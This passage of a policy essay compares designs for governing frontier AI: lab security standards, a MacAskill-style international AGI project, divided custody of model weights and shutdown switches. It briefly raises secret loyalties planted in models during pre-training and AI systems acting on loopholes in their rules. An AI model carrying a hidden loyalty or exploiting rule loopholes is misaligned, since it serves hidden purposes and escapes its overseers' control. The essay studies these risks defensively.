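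Barring the project from other business would limit its profits and political influence, but would do less to prevent a seizure. The project would still need its strongest models for safety tests and, in the fuller version, for automating its own research. Anyone who seized it would get those models and the only team in the West able to train their successors. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training could also pass into every company's products, although companies that held the weights could look for it.

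If the project stopped sharing, the companies could keep selling the models they had. But they would fall behind, like a thief with a stolen copy, because none of them could train a replacement.

### A few labs under one standard

Another option is to keep two to five projects and hold them all to one security standard, which Hadshar thinks the US government could help them meet. In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading labs proposed common rules of this general kind. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all wanted independent testing before release and a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

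Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagree about how much power the government should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, because under it a federal agency could block a release from the first day. Hassabis prefers something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Reviews under his plan would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model. Altman wants a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

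Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* reports that, under Hassabis's plan for a U.S.-led watchdog, labs would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to have it running by the end of 2026. AI companies had also offered common standards to the G7 governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the governments to accept, provided that they and civil society helped to write the standards and could enforce them. A thief would choose the least careful lab, and a purely voluntary standard would do little about that lab.

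To address theft, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards for their weights, stage regular practice attacks on their own systems, and work with the government against major threats.

However, blocking a release is a poor penalty for weak security. The weights stay on the lab's servers either way, and holding a model back can make it more tempting to steal. A regulator would do better to act before training starts. Forethought suggests that labs should need approval from a central body to train a significantly more capable model. Belfield would let labs accumulate enough chips for frontier training only if they follow the rules.

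Seizing all of frontier AI would require taking over every lab, but capturing the regulator might be enough to control what the labs could release. A corrupt official could block releases from every company except a favoured one without having access to any model's weights. Amodei would therefore let the government block models only because of four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the others. He also wants protections against political favouritism.

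### An international project

The philosopher Will MacAskill set out the most detailed design for an international project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026. He wants a group of mostly democratic countries to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that they can slow down at dangerous moments and no single country controls the result. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

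The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan is even more important, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would agree not to train models above a certain size outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

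Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project in which the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. According to the series, giving allies a say in only a few decisions should make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

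Those few decisions include choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and changing the treaty. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. Companies can buy up to 23 percent of the shares but get no votes. If they bought all 23 percent and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would have 68 percent of the vote, more than the two-thirds needed. The other founders' agreement would then be the only remaining check on the United States.

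MacAskill also tries to make theft less attractive. Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members, including by hacking. They would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade.

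The money alone might not deter a great power. Half of the reserved shares would be split equally among countries and half by population, so China would get a little under 1 percent of the project. The right to trade could be worth far more to it, but copying a file often leaves no trace. A government that saw a one-in-four chance of getting caught would hold back only if good standing was worth more than four times its expected gain from the theft. The promise about sovereignty may therefore be more useful, because it gives China less reason to want the weights. But China would have to believe the promise, and the threat of losing good standing would not deter criminals and terrorists, who would have none to lose.

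An international project could also be easier to steal from than a national one because more governments would be involved, and MacAskill lists this among its drawbacks. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a project with many member states could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea.

Belfield takes the danger seriously and mentions Fuchs, whom the Americans had accepted on Britain's word. He judges that an allied project would be less secure than a purely American one but more secure than a private company. He would therefore put the data centres in the United States and have American agencies run their security. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. Allies would be consulted but have no formal vote, so their power would come from being able to leave and take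 their money, researchers and chip-making equipment with them. He also expects rivals to fear a surprise attack less, since several governments would find it hard to agree to one in secret.

MacAskill would instead put half of the computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. That would give spies more sites to try, but it would leave the United States with less to gain by seizing the machines on its own soil. He has since become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks AI may speed up its own development less dramatically than he once thought, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

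### Divided custody and the host's advantage

To make seizure harder still, MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could use them unless six agreed. Under this kind of divided custody, no single party can run or copy the model alone. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing.

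The method is easiest to see with three people, any two of whom can unlock the weights together. The key is a number. An engineer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each person one point on the line. Any two people can use their points to draw the line and read off the key. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people out of nine, the engineer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

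This protects a stored model very well. If a thief had an independent 20 percent chance of stealing each founder's share, the chance of getting at least six of the nine would be about 0.3 percent. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a sensible thief would instead attack a data centre where the model was running. The state that controls the building could do the same, using soldiers and taking as much time as it needed.

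Several technical proposals would narrow this gap:

- *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes keeping the weights in a purpose-built device with a minimal connection to the outside. It would replace dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights today. A host that seized the device might still be able to use the model, even if it could not copy it.
- *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model across many participants, each of whom handles only part of it, so that the full weights never exist in one place. The design assumes that no participant has more than a small part of the computing power needed. A country with half the project's chips would not fit that assumption.
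- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt a model as they train it, so that nobody can run it outside approved sites without a key from an oversight body. This stops a thief from using the file elsewhere, but does not prevent misuse inside the approved sites.

Partners would also need to check that the host had not secretly copied the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that keeping weights at a few sites works only if another party can verify the security there, including against insiders, and that building such strong security could take many years.

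Shared control has at least worked on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined. The three organisations put a model and biology data in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, where each side could approve or refuse every computation. The evaluation itself took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2, which is small and already public, and neither side was trying to cheat.

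If the host took over the machines, the other founders could refuse to unlock the next model, but the current one might already be running. MacAskill would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. But if each of the nine countries with switches had a 2 percent chance a year of using them recklessly or by mistake, the project would have a 17 percent chance of an unnecessary shutdown every year. The host's soldiers might also disconnect the switches before anyone used them.

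MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept such switches. A milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The United States could then still seize its half of the machines, and perhaps a working model, but it would lose the other half and probably its supply of new chips. It could no longer take over quietly and would have to break openly with eight allies, which a president might or might not risk.

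### A national project with safeguards

If a government builds a central project despite the risk of a coup, Forethought recommends a public-private partnership instead of nationalisation. Several organisations would sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees and courts would oversee the project, ideally along with allied governments. Written rules would require the AI to obey the law and forbid anyone from using it for personal or party gain. No senior official could make too many decisions alone.

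These safeguards address the secret loyalties, obedient workforces and exclusive access described earlier. Separate human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Research that used a lot of computing power would need approval from more people, because it would be most likely to produce a loyalty that others could not detect. Several bodies would share access to the strongest models.

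Somebody would still have to interpret the rules, and Forethought sees a danger in each obvious choice. AI systems that followed the intentions of the people who wrote the rules might serve purposes nobody else knew about. If the systems deferred to a committee, its members could give themselves power. If the systems interpreted the rules themselves, they might act on a loophole no one had foreseen. Forethought most firmly recommends testing the rules in advance against a huge number of strange cases.

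None of this would do much to stop a foreign spy, and the extra overseers would slightly increase the number of people who could leak. The main remaining threat of seizure would come from the head of government, who could replace officials and pressure the overseers. If he broke the rules, people outside his control would have to find out and have enough power to stop him. That is more likely when the overseers include his political opponents and can see the project's records without asking him.

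Forethought thinks some safeguards would be hard for one leader to remove. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and a contract could give each side a veto over an especially dangerous project. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 makes this protection look weaker, although a government would find it harder to blacklist its only supplier.

### Whether the rules would last

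The main objection to any central project, however well designed, is that it may ignore its checks once it is very powerful. Forethought raises this concern and has not seen a plan to prevent it that it finds nearly strong enough. A rival lab is harder to remove than an inspection programme, which the project's director can end with a memo.

A project far ahead of everyone else might choose to give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders. Forethought notes that this choice would be the project's own. Cotton-Barratt thinks designing the institution in charge of such a project could be the most important constitutional question in history.

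Rival projects may not last. A government can merge them, or the leading company can buy them or outpace their research. Belfield describes how his allied partnership could absorb the remaining private labs without banning any of them. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so the labs would have to join it or settle for smaller models.

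Forethought's remedies for a project that gets far ahead include outside oversight and requiring it to sell cheap access to models near its best. But a government would have to enforce those rules too, and could repeal them. Competition is more durable, mainly because the mergers or purchases that would end it tend to be slow and public, which gives courts, employees and voters time to object. It offers much less protection if one lab pulls ahead in a few months through automated research, because the lab wouldn't have to announce its lead.

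Rules about sharing power sometimes hold even when they reduce a dominant country's control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes, though important decisions also needed some support from allies. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, and under the new agreement of 1973 it accepted a 40 percent limit on its votes and its company stopped managing the system.

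The United States had good reasons to keep that promise. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed ground stations abroad. It also gave up less than an AI project's host would. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so American security did not depend on Intelsat, whereas one AI model might serve both businesses and the military. An AI project would also need its partners less if it could stockpile chips or learn to make them at home. Belfield's allies could still threaten to leave, but the threat would then be much weaker.

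Other countries could protect themselves better by building a rival of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers" pool their pre-training and specialised data to reach the frontier. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, thinks that no middle-sized country could pay for such a project alone and that a coalition of liberal democracies is the most likely to try. An American president could not merge the coalition's project into his own by decree, but Leicht expects that the United States might put pressure on the coalition's members through trade and military cooperation. The members' data centres would also give thieves another place to steal a frontier model from.
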